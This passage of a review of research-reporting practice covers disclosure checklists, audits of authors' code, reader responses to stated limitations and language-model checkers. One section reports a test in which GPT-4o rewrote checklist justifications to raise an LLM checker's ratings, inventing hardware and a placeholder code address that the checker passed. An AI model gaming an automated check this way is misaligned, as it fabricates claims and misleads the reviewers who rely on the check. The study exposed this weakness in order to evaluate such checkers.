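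They take high scores as a sign that authors were lazy or that reviewers would struggle to verify the answers, but there is often a simpler explanation. One section called "Experimental setup" can properly describe the computing budget, the model settings and the software packages, which the form covers in three separate questions. A high score identifies checklists worth reading closely, but it is weak evidence of whether the answers are true.

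Some authors contradicted themselves by answering "no" to a general question and then "yes" to a detailed one beneath it. For example, they might say that they had not used or created any datasets, code or models, and then that they had documented them. Jinnath and Zhao found at least one such contradiction in 281 of the main-conference checklists, or 15.5%, and in 18.1% of those from Findings. Their abstract gives a rate of 6% for all checklists, which is impossible if the rates in the two tracks are 15.5% and 18.1%. The figures in the results are the better ones to use because they come with counts.

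At least one answer in each of these checklists is wrong, so contradictions are better evidence of carelessness than short justifications are. The number of contradictions is also a lower limit on the number of wrong answers, since an author's wrong answers can agree with each other. But some contradictions may be due to the form. More than half of the affected papers had a contradiction in the questions on datasets, code and models. Authors who had created nothing new may have overlooked the word "use" in the general question there.

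Jinnath and Zhao propose that the form should disable the detailed questions once an author answers "no" to the general one. This would remove the contradictions but not necessarily the errors behind them. An author who had wrongly denied using any datasets would no longer see the question about dataset licences, and readers would lose the contradictory answer that could have alerted them to the mistake. It would be safer to show the author the conflict and ask them to resolve it.

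They also recommend a minimum word count for justifications. This would prevent empty boxes, but authors with nothing to add could write longer boilerplate.

Checklist answers show little sign of separating stronger papers from weaker ones. Authors in the main conference answered "yes" to 57.8% of questions, compared with 55.5% in Findings. A low share of "yes" answers is also not necessarily a failing. Jinnath and Zhao measure compliance by how often authors tick "yes", and the questions about human annotators scored lowest. Authors who used no annotators cannot truthfully answer "yes" to those questions.

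### A language model that checks the answers

At NeurIPS in 2024, Goldberg and colleagues tested an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare authors' checklists with their papers. For each question, the model received the author's answer and justification, the conference's guidelines and the text of the paper. It returned comments and a rating, which the assistant showed to authors as either "no concerns" or "needs improvement". Reviewers did not see the results.

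Authors used the assistant voluntarily, before the submission deadline. They ran 184 different papers through it a total of 234 times. *Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, a later summary by Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, reports that 17,491 papers were submitted to the conference, so the assistant checked about 1% of them. The volunteers were probably more conscientious about the checklist than most authors, or at least more curious about the software.

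The researchers received 78 replies from 63 people to a survey they took after using the assistant. About 70% found the assistant useful, and a similar share planned to change their paper or checklist. The later summary counts 65 replies, in which 59 people had expected the assistant to be useful beforehand and 46 found that it was.

Of the 52 replies that described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 of excessive strictness. Authors often said the assistant had asked for something that was already in the paper. It treated one study as involving human subjects because the paper discussed "interpretability", meaning how well people can understand a model's workings. It asked another author, who had described a thought experiment, for more detail about the experimental setup.

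The complaints about strictness are understandable, because the model gave so many warnings that authors would struggle to tell which ones mattered. Every submission got "needs improvement" on at least eight of the 15 questions, and more than half got it on 12 or more, even though the researchers had told the model to use its lowest score sparingly.

In 39 of the 40 cases where authors resubmitted a paper, they had rewritten at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that authors may have added content in response to the assistant's comments, but do not claim that the assistant caused the changes, since authors often revise just before a deadline anyway.

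The justifications got longer, but the assistant may have helped authors fill in the form more than it helped them report their research. When the survey invited authors to describe their planned changes, 14 said they would improve their justifications, six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing to the paper itself, and at most two mentioned the discussion of limitations.

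The model's ratings changed little in response to authors' revisions. When authors rewrote a justification, its rating improved in 13% of cases and worsened in 5%. When they changed neither the answer nor the justification, the rating improved in 7% and worsened in 12%, either because the paper had changed or the model was inconsistent.

Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether someone could get better ratings by rewriting the justifications without changing the paper. They gave the checklists to a second model, GPT-4o, which had three tries at revising each justification using the assistant's comments. They kept the version with the highest score and ran it through the assistant three more times, so that a single lucky score would not count as a success. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions.

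Some of the new justifications were false. GPT-4o had described computer hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and made up a placeholder web address for the authors' code. The assistant passed both. It could have checked the hardware against the paper's text, but it could not open links to check the address. NeurIPS (2024) concluded in its summary of the trial that such an assistant can help authors but may be a poor substitute for human review.

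The test covered one system, which used a 2024 model and fairly simple instructions. A newer model might well notice invented hardware. But if a conference used software to approve checklists, authors would still have an incentive to run the same kind of software beforehand and revise their justifications until they passed. A checker that ignored the justifications and searched the paper and code for evidence would be harder to fool in this way.

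### What would show that the NeurIPS checklist works

In their report on the 2019 program, Pineau and colleagues wrote that they had no conclusive evidence that it improved papers. They found that 34% of reviewers considered the checklist answers useful, and that these reviewers gave higher scores. They take this as a sign that the checklist helps both reviewers and authors. But reviewers who like a paper may be more inclined to say that its checklist was helpful.

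They listed as open questions how accurately authors answer the checklist and how it affects the quality of papers. The later studies described here settle neither. Magnusson and colleagues, and Jinnath and Zhao, studied different checklists at different conferences. Goldberg and colleagues studied the NeurIPS checklist, but they tested software for checking it and had no control group.

The 2019 findings may not apply to the current version either, since compulsory justifications and publication might make authors more careful.

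To answer the first question, assessors would have to read a random sample of papers and compare each checklist answer with the text, as assessors did in the medical trials. For some answers, they would also need to run the authors' code. This would show how often "yes" is true, but not whether the checklist changed what authors reported, because they might have reported the same things without it.

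To test whether checklist questions improve reporting, the conference could leave a few of them off the form for a random half of its authors. Suppose that 50% of papers adequately report an item without the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, assessors would have to read about 390 papers from each half. The expert check at *BMJ Open* took 87 minutes per manuscript. At that rate, the assessment would take about 1,130 hours, or roughly eight months for one person.

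Such a trial would probably underestimate the checklist's total effect, since many authors have filled it in for years and would keep reporting the same things out of habit. It would still show whether the questions make a difference now.

No one has yet run such a trial at a machine-learning conference. The closest comparison is the trial at *PLOS ONE*, where a compulsory checklist whose answers nobody verified raised the median paper's completeness by less than three percentage points. NeurIPS might see a larger improvement because it publishes the answers, but the forms from EMNLP suggest that publication alone does not make authors careful. A small average effect, mostly on items that are easy to report, seems most likely.

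## Disclosures checked against independent assessments

Suppose two trials of exercise for back pain each report one limitation, a short follow-up. That was the first trial's only serious weakness, but in the second, a nurse could read the treatment allocation through the envelopes, and the authors knew it. The two limitations sections are identical, so neither counting the limitations nor reading the sections closely will show which authors were candid. Finding out requires a second account of the study, which might come from the authors in private, the rest of the paper, an expert's assessment or a rerun of the code. These accounts can be wrong too, and how much a paper seems to omit depends partly on how strict the comparison is.

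### What authors admit in private

For *The Hidden Research Paper* (2002), Richard Horton of *The Lancet* asked the 54 listed contributors to ten of the journal's papers about their study's key findings, strengths, weaknesses, place in the wider evidence, implications and next steps. Thirty-six replied, and he compared their answers with one another and with the published articles. Contributors often admitted important weaknesses that the article left out. They also frequently disagreed about what their findings meant, and readers of the articles would rarely have known it.

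Horton's survey helps to distinguish authors who are unaware of weaknesses in their work from those who are unwilling to discuss them. Keserlioglu and colleagues could not make this distinction when they saw limitations being added to manuscripts during peer review. Horton's contributors knew about the weaknesses in their papers, at least by the time he asked, although some may have learned about them from readers after publication. He chose the ten papers deliberately and analysed the answers qualitatively, so his "often" cannot be turned into a rate for medical papers in general.

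It is also uncertain who kept the weaknesses out. In the Peer Review Congress' *2001 Abstracts* (2001), Horton presented early results based on complete answers from five groups of contributors. He reported that contributors who had done less of the writing were more critical of the study, and suggested that whoever stood to gain most credit might be hiding their criticism. In the abstract of the 2002 paper, he no longer makes that comparison and refers more generally to "(self-)censored criticism". Some criticism may have been left out for a more ordinary reason, such as one person drafting the discussion and nobody else pushing to include it.

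Researchers' other publications can also expose an omission. In another of the Peer Review Congress abstracts, Gøtzsche and Olsen compared reports of breast-screening trials in leading medical journals with less prominent papers, letters, theses and other documents. Three of the leading-journal reports did not mention that the researchers had randomized more women than they reported on. Leaving people out after randomization can bias a trial, and someone who read only the main report would have had no reason to suspect the omission.

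### Checklists compared with the papers they describe

A completed checklist contains specific claims about a paper, so anyone with both documents can check them. David Blanco, who later ran the trial of expert checking at *BMJ Open*, and several colleagues did this in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually*. They randomly selected 12 randomized trials from *Trials*, *BMJ Open* and *PLOS ONE*, which publish authors' completed checklists. They examined six items that matter for assessing bias, including the random sequence, allocation concealment, blinding and losses of participants.

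Half of the authors had filled in the wrong checklist. Six trials had a feature covered by a CONSORT extension, such as randomizing groups of people instead of individuals. None of the six teams used the relevant extension, although the newest of these extensions dated from 2012 and all six teams submitted after May 2015.

Of the other six trials, only one had a checklist that fully matched its paper. Some mismatches were minor, since Blanco's team also marked authors down when the information was in the paper but the checklist gave the wrong location. But only one paper adequately described how the researchers had generated the random sequence. In another case, the authors claimed to have reported allocation concealment but wrote only that someone had made a card for each possible order of the test conditions and picked one "blindly" for each participant. Readers cannot tell from this whether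 anyone could have known or changed the assignment.

The authors with the cards may well have thought they had answered the question. Blanco's team suggest that researchers struggle to understand what some items require, and that the form can mislead them. The item on blinding began with "If done", which could lead researchers reporting an unblinded trial to think they need not mention blinding. The team also suspect that a completed checklist falsely reassures editors and reviewers. They propose that authors update the checklist's page numbers before publication, which would give editors a chance to check the answers again.

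With only six trials, the true share of checklists that fully match could be anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. The later trial at *BMJ Open* makes a low share more likely, since its manuscripts reported many core items poorly despite their completed checklists.

Systematic reviews often claim to have followed the PRISMA reporting guideline. *Adherence to PRISMA 2020 statement assessed through the expanded checklist* (Ivaldi, Burgos and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim in 67 reviews of treatments that reported using the 2020 version. The reviews came from a random sample of search results for 2022 and early 2023 that excluded Cochrane reviews, which follow stricter rules. The average review satisfied 43% of the checklist's 42 items and sub-items, and the best satisfied 76%.

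About 90% of these reviews adequately discussed the limitations of the evidence they had collected, which were mostly weaknesses in other people's studies. Only 12% adequately reported their own search strategy, and 9% adequately covered the assessment of bias from missing results. Counting the reviews that discuss limitations would therefore have made them look much more open than checking their methods did.

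The scoring was strict, however. A review failed an item if any essential element was missing, or if the item did not apply and the authors did not say so. Only one review passed the item on changes to the original plan, but many of the others may have had no changes to report. The 43% therefore combines serious omissions with trivial ones.

Ivaldi and colleagues also had no comparison group of reviews that did not claim to follow PRISMA. *Quality of reporting of systematic reviews and meta-analyses in emergency medicine* provides one, using the older 27-item version. Reviews that mentioned PRISMA adequately reported only slightly more items than reviews that did not (18.6 against 17.8), and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.214). Reviews in journals that required PRISMA adequately reported 19.2 items, compared with 17.2 for reviews elsewhere (p = 0.001), though those journals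 may also have attracted better reviews.

### Limitations that expert reviewers found

When Cochrane reviewers assess a trial's risk of bias, they look for flaws independently of its authors and give a short reason for each rating. *A Comparison of Self-Acknowledged Limitations With Risk-of-Bias Assessments From Systematic Reviews* (Menke, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2025) checked the limitations acknowledged in 803 articles against these ratings.

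The researchers took the ratings from tables in 145 Cochrane reviews and kept the 3,172 entries at high or unclear risk of bias. A language model, Llama 3.3, rewrote each terse entry as a sentence. Other software then sorted these sentences by type of limitation, such as blinding or missing data, along with sentences in the original articles that appeared to admit a limitation. If reviewers had criticized a trial's blinding, for instance, the researchers checked whether its authors had admitted a limitation of that type.

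On average, authors had not acknowledged 56.67% of the limitations that reviewers identified. The figure was 38.10% for high-risk limitations and 53.01% for unclear ones.

These numbers look inconsistent. Every limitation from the tables was either high-risk or unclear, so if Menke and colleagues had pooled them all, the total would have to lie between 38.10% and 53.01%. They may instead have calculated a percentage for each article and averaged the articles, which can push the total above both parts. Take three invented articles:

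| Article | High-risk limitations | Unclear limitations | Share not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, not acknowledged | None | 100% |
| B | None | 1, not acknowledged | 100% |
| C | 1, acknowledged | 1, acknowledged | 0% |

The average across all three articles is 67%. The average is 50% both for high-risk limitations, which only A and C have, and for unclear limitations, which only B and C have. The abstract's phrase "on average" fits this explanation, but Menke and colleagues do not describe the calculation, so it remains a guess.

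The high-risk figure is the most useful of the three, because an "unclear" rating may reflect only a missing detail, in which case the authors had no flaw to disclose.

In a 2001 Peer Review Congress abstract, Huwiler and colleagues warned against confusing poor reporting with poor methods. They scored 60 trial reports on a 30-item scale based on CONSORT. The median score was 18 both for reports that described excluding patients after randomization and for reports of trials in which all patients were analysed in their assigned groups. It was 11.5 for reports that did not make clear which had been done. A well-reported trial could therefore have used either method, and an unclear report was mostly a sign of poor reporting in general.

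Matching by type also makes authors look more candid than they were. Suppose reviewers criticize the back-pain trial because a third of the exercise group dropped out, but its authors mention only that a few patients skipped a question about sleep. Matching by type would count the criticism as acknowledged because both statements concern missing data.

Some matches will also be coincidences. Because 69% of the articles acknowledged a limitation in their outcome measures, pairing reviewers' criticisms of outcome measures with articles at random would still produce a match about 69% of the time. Menke and colleagues could estimate how often this happens by comparing each trial's risk-of-bias table with the limitations from a different trial.

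A disclosed flaw could also be counted as omitted. If authors wrote that patients knew their treatment and that this might have affected their pain scores, software could file the sentence under outcome measures while the reviewers' criticism went under blinding. Authors may also think some limitations too obvious to mention, such as the fact that patients in an exercise programme know they are doing it. Still, the broad categories probably hide more omissions than they wrongly add, so the true share of high-risk flaws that authors left out is more likely to be above 38% than below it.

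### Running the authors' code

In computational research, an assessor can rerun part of a study to check the authors' description of it. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) reports an audit of 36 papers accepted at STAI-X 2026. The conference required any problems to be resolved before a paper could appear in its proceedings.

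For each table or figure with experimental results, authors named the script that produced it, the command to run and the expected output. They declared whether their materials could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all. An AI agent, a system that can run programs and act on the results, spent up to 30 minutes on each of 133 results. A second agent checked its findings and decided whether the authors needed to explain or repair anything. Human reviewers approved every request before it went to the authors, and compared the reproduced figures with the published ones.

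A failed run alone did not show that something was wrong. The agent obtained no new output for 85 results, but for 68 of them it found no reason to ask the authors for anything. For example, an experiment might need more time than the audit allowed, or the authors might have declared that they could share only a demonstration. Even among the 48 successful runs, three gave mismatched or incomplete results that the authors needed to address.

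The audit led to 20 requests across ten papers, 14 of them for missing code. Nine concerned a single paper, whose authors conceded that several scripts their checklist listed as available were missing. They supplied the scripts and corrected the checklist. All ten teams updated their code, and two also revised their manuscripts. The reviewers closed every request, but in six cases the agent had confirmed only that the missing code was present, without fully reproducing the result.

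The checks found problems in ten of 36 papers, which is probably an underestimate. Limited time and resources restricted the checks for 68 of the 133 results, so the absence of a request does not show that a paper's results can be reproduced.

Dong and colleagues also tested how authors' declarations affected the agent by repeating the audit on 39 results from the ten papers with problems, three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. With the completed checklists, 68 of 117 assessments (58%) called for action by authors, compared with 84 of 117 (72%) with blank ones. Many of the requests made only with blank checklists may have been unnecessary, because authors had already explained why a result could not be fully reproduced.

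But a declaration can also steer an auditor away from a problem. One paper's completed checklist directed the agent to assemble a table from saved results, and it did so in all three runs with that checklist. In one run with the blank form, the agent traced the numbers further back and found that the code for generating the data used a different threshold from the one in the paper. The saved results matched the table exactly, so following the checklist's instructions would not have revealed the discrepancy.

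For another paper, the checklist had the opposite effect. The authors had promised a script in the checklist, but it was missing. The agent asked for the script in all three runs with the completed checklist. In a run with a blank form, it noticed the gap but treated the script as optional. An auditor could first examine the code without the checklist, then compare the findings with it. This would keep the benefit of the authors' written promises and reduce the risk that the checklist biases the audit.

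The agent was inconsistent, flagging 22, 25 and 21 of the same 39 results for action in the three runs with completed checklists. It also reported one calculation as missing when the code was elsewhere in the authors' files, and a human reviewer withdrew the complaint. Dong and colleagues cite a similar mistake in a project to reproduce papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning. The project's organizers withdrew a claim that one paper was wrong after discovering that they had compared running times in different units.

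### The proposal to seal results as they appear

A paper's code can work without having produced the paper's numbers. Authors could submit a sound program but invent their figures or take them from a more favourable run. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, argue that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution", because an author who made up the results can still tick "yes" throughout. To show how little reviewers can see, they ask which of two plausible tables of results is real, then reveal that neither is.

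They want conferences to require a record of each experiment that its author cannot alter or disown. In their own system, K-Veritas, the author starts the experiment through a small program that records the code, the printed output and the computer's activity. The program condenses the record into a short digital fingerprint, which would change if anyone altered a single character. An independent service signs the fingerprint with a key that the author never holds, and anyone can check the record against the signature. To pass off an altered record, an author would have to forge the signature or find another record with the same fingerprint, both of which are practically impossible with current methods.

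This guarantee covers changes to the record, but an unaltered record may still describe a misleading experiment. A script could perform heavy but irrelevant computation and then print numbers its author chose in advance. K-Veritas compares the results with the hardware's activity to catch crude versions of this, but one of its 43 public records comes from an evaluation that lasted 1.8 seconds, too short for that check to work. K-Veritas also counts failed and discarded runs, which makes it harder to report only the best one, but it cannot count runs the author made without it.

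Keita and Homan acknowledge most of these gaps but reply that cheating, which now takes only a text editor, would at least become harder. That is a reasonable defence against casual fabrication, but fabrication may not be the main problem. They cite a review of surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data at least once, while up to 34% admitted to other questionable practices. They also cite 294 papers with errors from data leakage. Those papers could all have reported their results exactly as computed, and would have received valid seals.

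Some of their evidence against checklists is also weak. They cite a 2018 survey which found that none of 400 papers from two artificial-intelligence conferences documented everything needed to reproduce the work. The survey appeared before NeurIPS made its reproducibility checklist compulsory, so it shows why conferences wanted checklists but doesn't measure how well they work.

The STAI-X audit suggests that the contrast between intention and execution is too sharp. Its checklist asked for a script, a command and an expected result, all of which someone could test, and at least one research team had to correct false answers. The objection applies to checklists that nobody verifies. A sealed record would add something, because an audit after the fact cannot prove which run produced the published numbers. But sealing the run with the wrong threshold would only have preserved the mistake, and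 somebody would still have had to compare the code with the paper.

Keita and Homan recognize that a single signing service could gain too much power over which results count as legitimate, so they propose several independent ones. They add that a paper without a sealed record could still be accepted. Yet in the final phase of their plan, conferences would reject such papers without review or single them out for extra scrutiny. That would be hard on researchers whose employers or computing providers do not allow outside monitoring, even if they report their results honestly.

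## How readers and reviewers respond to stated limitations

Even a true and specific limitation does little if readers ignore it, and authors have a reason to leave it out if they expect reviewers to hold it against them. Several randomized experiments have tested how readers respond to limitations and similar warnings, but there is much less evidence on reviewers.

### Limitations in an abstract

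Few abstracts mention limitations, although some doctors read only the abstract. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014) tested whether adding limitations would change readers' minds. They took abstracts from 30 published systematic reviews that favoured a treatment and replaced the treatment's name with "intervention A". For each abstract, they wrote one or two sentences of limitations, based on the full paper, and put them just before the conclusion. In a review of bladder cancer treatments, for example, they added that the trials were small and unblinded and that two had closed early.

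Yavchitz and colleagues asked 300 clinicians who had published clinical trials to read one abstract each, with or without the limitations, and rate their confidence in the results from 0 to 10. The average rating was 4.4 with the limitations and 4.6 without. They had designed the trial to detect a drop of one point, and the confidence interval rules out a drop that large.

These readers may have expected the weaknesses. More than half had written a systematic review themselves, and confidence was low in both groups. An expert who assumes that most reviews rest on small, imperfect trials learns little from a sentence confirming it. She should lose confidence only if the weaknesses are worse than she assumed, and gain some if they are milder. Across 30 reviews, these changes could cancel out in the average. To check, the researchers would have to compare the ratings for each abstract, but five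 readers per version are too few for a reliable comparison.

The unchanged conclusions are another possible explanation. In the cancer example, readers saw a list of serious weaknesses followed immediately by a confident statement that the treatment worked better than the alternative.

### Spin in the conclusion

In another 2014 trial, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron and colleagues rewrote abstracts, including their conclusions, to remove spin, which is wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. Authors can do this by stressing a favourable secondary outcome, for example, or a subgroup of patients who did well. The researchers chose published cancer trials that had found no statistically significant effect on their main outcome but had spin in the abstract's conclusion. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an original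 abstract or a rewritten one.

The table shows ratings from both trials on scales from 0 to 10. The averages for the spin trial come from The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*.

| Change to the abstract | What clinicians rated | With the change | Without it | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding limitations | Confidence in the results | 4.4 | 4.6 | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.4) |
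| Adding limitations | Benefit of the treatment | 4.3 | 4.4 | −0.1 (−0.7 to 0.4) |
| Adding limitations | Rigour of the review | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.4 (−0.2 to 1.0) |
| Removing spin | Benefit of the treatment | 2.9 | 3.6 | −0.71 (−1.35 to −0.07) |
| Removing spin | Rigour of the trial | 5.1 | 4.5 | 0.59 (p = 0.034) |
| Removing spin | Interest in the full article | 4.3 | 5.1 | −0.77 (−1.47 to −0.08) |

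Clinicians who read the abstracts with spin rated the trials as less rigorous but the treatments as more beneficial than did clinicians who read them with the spin removed. They seem to have noticed a problem but not corrected for it enough. The effect was modest, and even these readers were sceptical of the treatments. Removing spin did not significantly change how important clinicians thought the study was or whether they wanted another trial.

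The evidence that readers pay more attention to conclusions than to limitations is weak, because the two effects on perceived benefit differ by only about 0.6 points, with an interval from roughly −0.2 to 1.4, and the trials used different kinds of paper. If readers do pay more attention to conclusions, most of the authors in ter Riet's survey who admitted a limitation lost much of the value of admitting it by leaving their conclusions unchanged. A trial could test this directly by giving some readers an added limitation, some a more modest conclusion, and some both.

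### Caveats in the news

Members of the public notice caveats in short news stories. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) asked 83 people online to read nine stories each and rate, from 0 to 100, how confident the researchers were in their findings. One story reported that testosterone reduced people's ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes. Some readers saw no caveat, some saw a general one about the need for more research, and some saw the general caveat plus a specific reason for caution, such as the simplicity of the task.

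General caveats lowered the ratings by 13.6 points and specific ones by 18.9, so boilerplate had about 70% of the effect of a real explanation. In another experiment, with 99 people, even meaningless caveats lowered the ratings by 6.3 points. In the testosterone story, the supposed caveat was that the hormone had also increased activity in part of the brain, which is no reason to doubt the finding. The same fact had no detectable effect on the ratings when it was introduced as an exciting development, so readers were probably responding to the word "caveat" or "limitation".

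This is discouraging for anyone who wants specific disclosure, since a vague sentence already makes researchers look much more cautious. The measure is also weak, because Bott and colleagues asked how confident the researchers seemed but not whether readers believed the finding. A reader who decides that the researchers were careful could trust their result more.

The experiments differ from Yavchitz's in other ways that could explain the larger effect. Their readers were not experts, and each saw stories both with and without caveats, which made the contrast easier to notice.

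In these experiments, caveats did not make stories detectably less interesting or harder to understand. In one test, appealing stories scored 10 points higher for interest than dull ones, while caveats made a difference of only 0.2 points. Bott and colleagues also asked 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom which of 16 press releases deserved coverage. The students were about as likely to choose a release that warned against inferring cause and effect as one that didn't, although a few gave the warning as a reason for rejecting a release.

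Studies of actual news coverage give less clear results. Sumner and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, found that 63% of press releases with a caveat about a causal claim led to news stories, compared with 47% of those without one. For caveats about health advice, the figures were 48% and 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Press officers may add caveats mainly to releases that are already newsworthy, so the first result doesn't show that caveats attract coverage. Bott and colleagues cite another observational study, by Schat and colleagues, that found slightly less coverage for releases with caveats.

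### Do reviewers punish candor?

Reviewers have more power over authors than newspaper readers do, and authors fear them. Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 researchers and surveyed four more while developing *REAL ML*, a guide to writing about limitations in machine learning. They saw evidence that researchers perceive a stigma around disclosing limitations. They recruited many participants through Twitter, so the sample may overrepresent people who already cared about the subject.

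The same fear exists in other fields. Smith and colleagues cite a paper by Puhan and colleagues, who wrote that biomedical researchers believe in a threshold of transparency beyond which a manuscript's chance of acceptance falls, perhaps to zero. Smith and colleagues also describe two common kinds of limitations section, identified by Lingard and Watling, that look like responses to this fear. In one, authors beg reviewers for forgiveness, and in the other, they mention a weakness only to dismiss it.

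All this is evidence of what authors believe about reviewers. Nobody currently knows whether, or how far, they are right to fear that stating a limitation hurts a paper's chances. There seems to be no published experiment in which reviewers scored the same manuscript with and without a stated limitation, and no study of submissions that isolates the effect of stating one. Conferences have more often accepted papers with more "yes" answers on their checklists, but that association doesn't show how a candid answer affects a paper's chances.

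An experiment would need to separate the effect of admitting a flaw on reviewers' scores from the effect of the flaw itself. In the invented back-pain trial, any reviewer can see from the methods that follow-up was short. If reviewers gave the paper a lower score because the authors also called this a limitation, they would be punishing candor. But reviewers can learn about the thin envelopes only if the authors disclose them. A lower score would then be a reasonable response to a serious flaw, although the authors would still have scored higher by staying silent.

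A journal could test how reviewers respond to stated limitations by withholding the limitations paragraph from a randomly chosen group of them. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, ran a similar trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They randomized whether reviewers saw authors' conflict-of-interest declarations, and the trial covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts.

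### What conferences tell reviewers

NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review both promise to tell reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations. NeurIPS also asks reviewers to assess that honesty. Its main reviewing guidelines for 2026 make honesty part of a paper's quality, alongside whether the work is complete and its claims are well supported. Admitting a limitation can therefore help a paper on honesty but hurt it on completeness or support for its claims.

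In its guidelines, ACL Rolling Review warns reviewers against common but poor reasons for rejection, such as a narrow topic, negative results or the absence of an extra experiment that the paper's claims don't require. Authors can report reviews that demand such experiments, and the area chair, who oversees the reviewers, takes valid complaints into account. These rules should make it safer to admit that a study was narrow, but they don't, and probably shouldn't, protect authors who admit that their evidence fails to support their main claim.

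An invented example shows how much reviewers would have to reward authors for disclosing hidden flaws. Suppose a paper has a 30% chance of acceptance if reviewers never learn of a flaw, 15% if the authors disclose it and 5% if reviewers discover it themselves. Staying silent gives the authors better odds unless reviewers have more than a 60% chance of discovering the flaw. If rewarding openness raised the 15% to 25%, disclosure would give better odds whenever the chance of discovery exceeded 20%. But a reviewer reading a manuscript is unlikely to have even a 20% chance of discovering a flaw such as thin envelopes. Removing the penalty for disclosure entirely would mean accepting papers with known flaws as readily as papers that appear sound.

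### The argument that disclosure backfires

Experiments on conflicts of interest raise the possibility that disclosure leaves people worse informed. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) report that people generally discount advice too little, even when they know the adviser has a motive to mislead them. Disclosure can also make the advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect clients to discount what they say, or because they feel entitled to after giving a warning (moral licensing).

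Together, these effects can outweigh the benefit of the warning. Suppose an adviser knows that a jar of coins is worth $18 but earns more if a client overestimates it. If he doesn't disclose this incentive, he says $20 and the client believes him. If he does disclose it, he says $24 and the client subtracts $2 to be safe, ending up at $22, which is further from the truth. Disclosure would have helped if the client had subtracted more than $4, or if the adviser had exaggerated no more than before.

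Later findings are mixed. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied both explanations for the advisers' behaviour further. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars to study advisers with reputations to protect. They warn that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that laboratory experiments disagree, and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm. They reply that disclosure looks most effective in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious.

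The finding that people discount conflicted advice too little probably also applies to vague limitations. A client who learns of a conflict of interest knows that the advice may be wrong, but not by how much. A reader who is told that "the sample was relatively small" knows hardly more. A specific limitation can show the direction of an error and sometimes its size, as when surgeons report that patients assigned to surgery never had it. Readers can correct for that much more easily, although they still have to make the effort.

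There is little evidence that stating limitations makes readers trust a paper more than they should. In Yavchitz's trial, readers rated reviews with stated limitations as slightly more rigorous, but the difference could be due to chance. Even a real increase in trust might be deserved if candid authors tend to do better work.

There is even less reason to think that admitting limitations leads authors to exaggerate more. Researchers have to publish results that others can compare with their conclusions, whereas a client may have only the adviser's word. If admitting limitations encouraged bolder claims, discussion sections should have become less hedged as authors added limitations during peer review. Keserlioglu and colleagues found no drop in hedging, although reviewers' requests for more cautious wording could have hidden one. Journals could test for the effect by telling a random half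 of authors about the limitations requirement only after they had submitted their conclusions.

Moral licensing could also make researchers less careful when they plan their next study, which would fit Neuroskeptic's comparison with confession. But the conflict-of-interest experiments concern what advisers say, so they support this only indirectly.

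## Limitations written by language models about existing papers

A language model that criticizes someone else's paper has no publication at stake, so it might state weaknesses that the authors preferred to leave out. Researchers usually test this by removing a paper's limitations section, giving the rest to a model, and comparing its output with a reference list of limitations. The assistant that NeurIPS tried in 2024 only compared authors' checklist answers with their papers.

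Newer models have replaced most of those in the early tests, so the early scores are now mainly of historical interest. Deciding what belongs on the reference list is the harder problem, and better models do not solve it.

### LimGen: matching the authors' own words

For *LimGen*, Faizullah, Urlana and Mishra (2024) collected 4,068 papers from computational linguistics conferences and used the papers' own limitations sections as reference answers. They gave models the main body of each paper, without the abstract, introduction or conclusion. Their largest model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, could not take in a whole paper at once. Their best system wrote limitations for one passage at a time, with a summary of the paper as context, and then merged the results into a single list.

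They scored the lists with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words or word sequences two texts share. T5, an older model, scored about 16 out of 100 on one version of the measure, compared with 12.7 for the basic Llama 2 system. But two industry professionals who rated the output for 50 papers found that the limitations T5 wrote made sense for only 20% of papers, against 38% for Llama 2. T5 often copied phrases from the paper, which may have raised its ROUGE score.

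The limitations written by the best system made sense for 70% of papers. For 28% of papers, they clearly overlapped with the authors' own, and for another 42% they partly overlapped. For 20% of papers, the output contained invented content, repetition or grammatical errors.

Faizullah and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the limitations. It ranked the systems in much the same order as the human raters, but it tended to give high marks to general limitations even when they were wrong for the paper. When the researchers asked it to recheck a limitation, it often missed the error until they pointed it out.

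### BAGELS: matching topics

*BAGELS* (Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues, 2025) changed both the reference answers and the scoring. For 2,802 NeurIPS papers, it added reviewers' criticisms from OpenReview, a website that publishes peer reviews. GPT-4o mini extracted the individual limitations, about eight per paper from the authors and ten from the reviews. The same model then judged whether each generated limitation was similar in content or topic to each reference limitation. "Coverage" is the share of reference limitations with at least one match.

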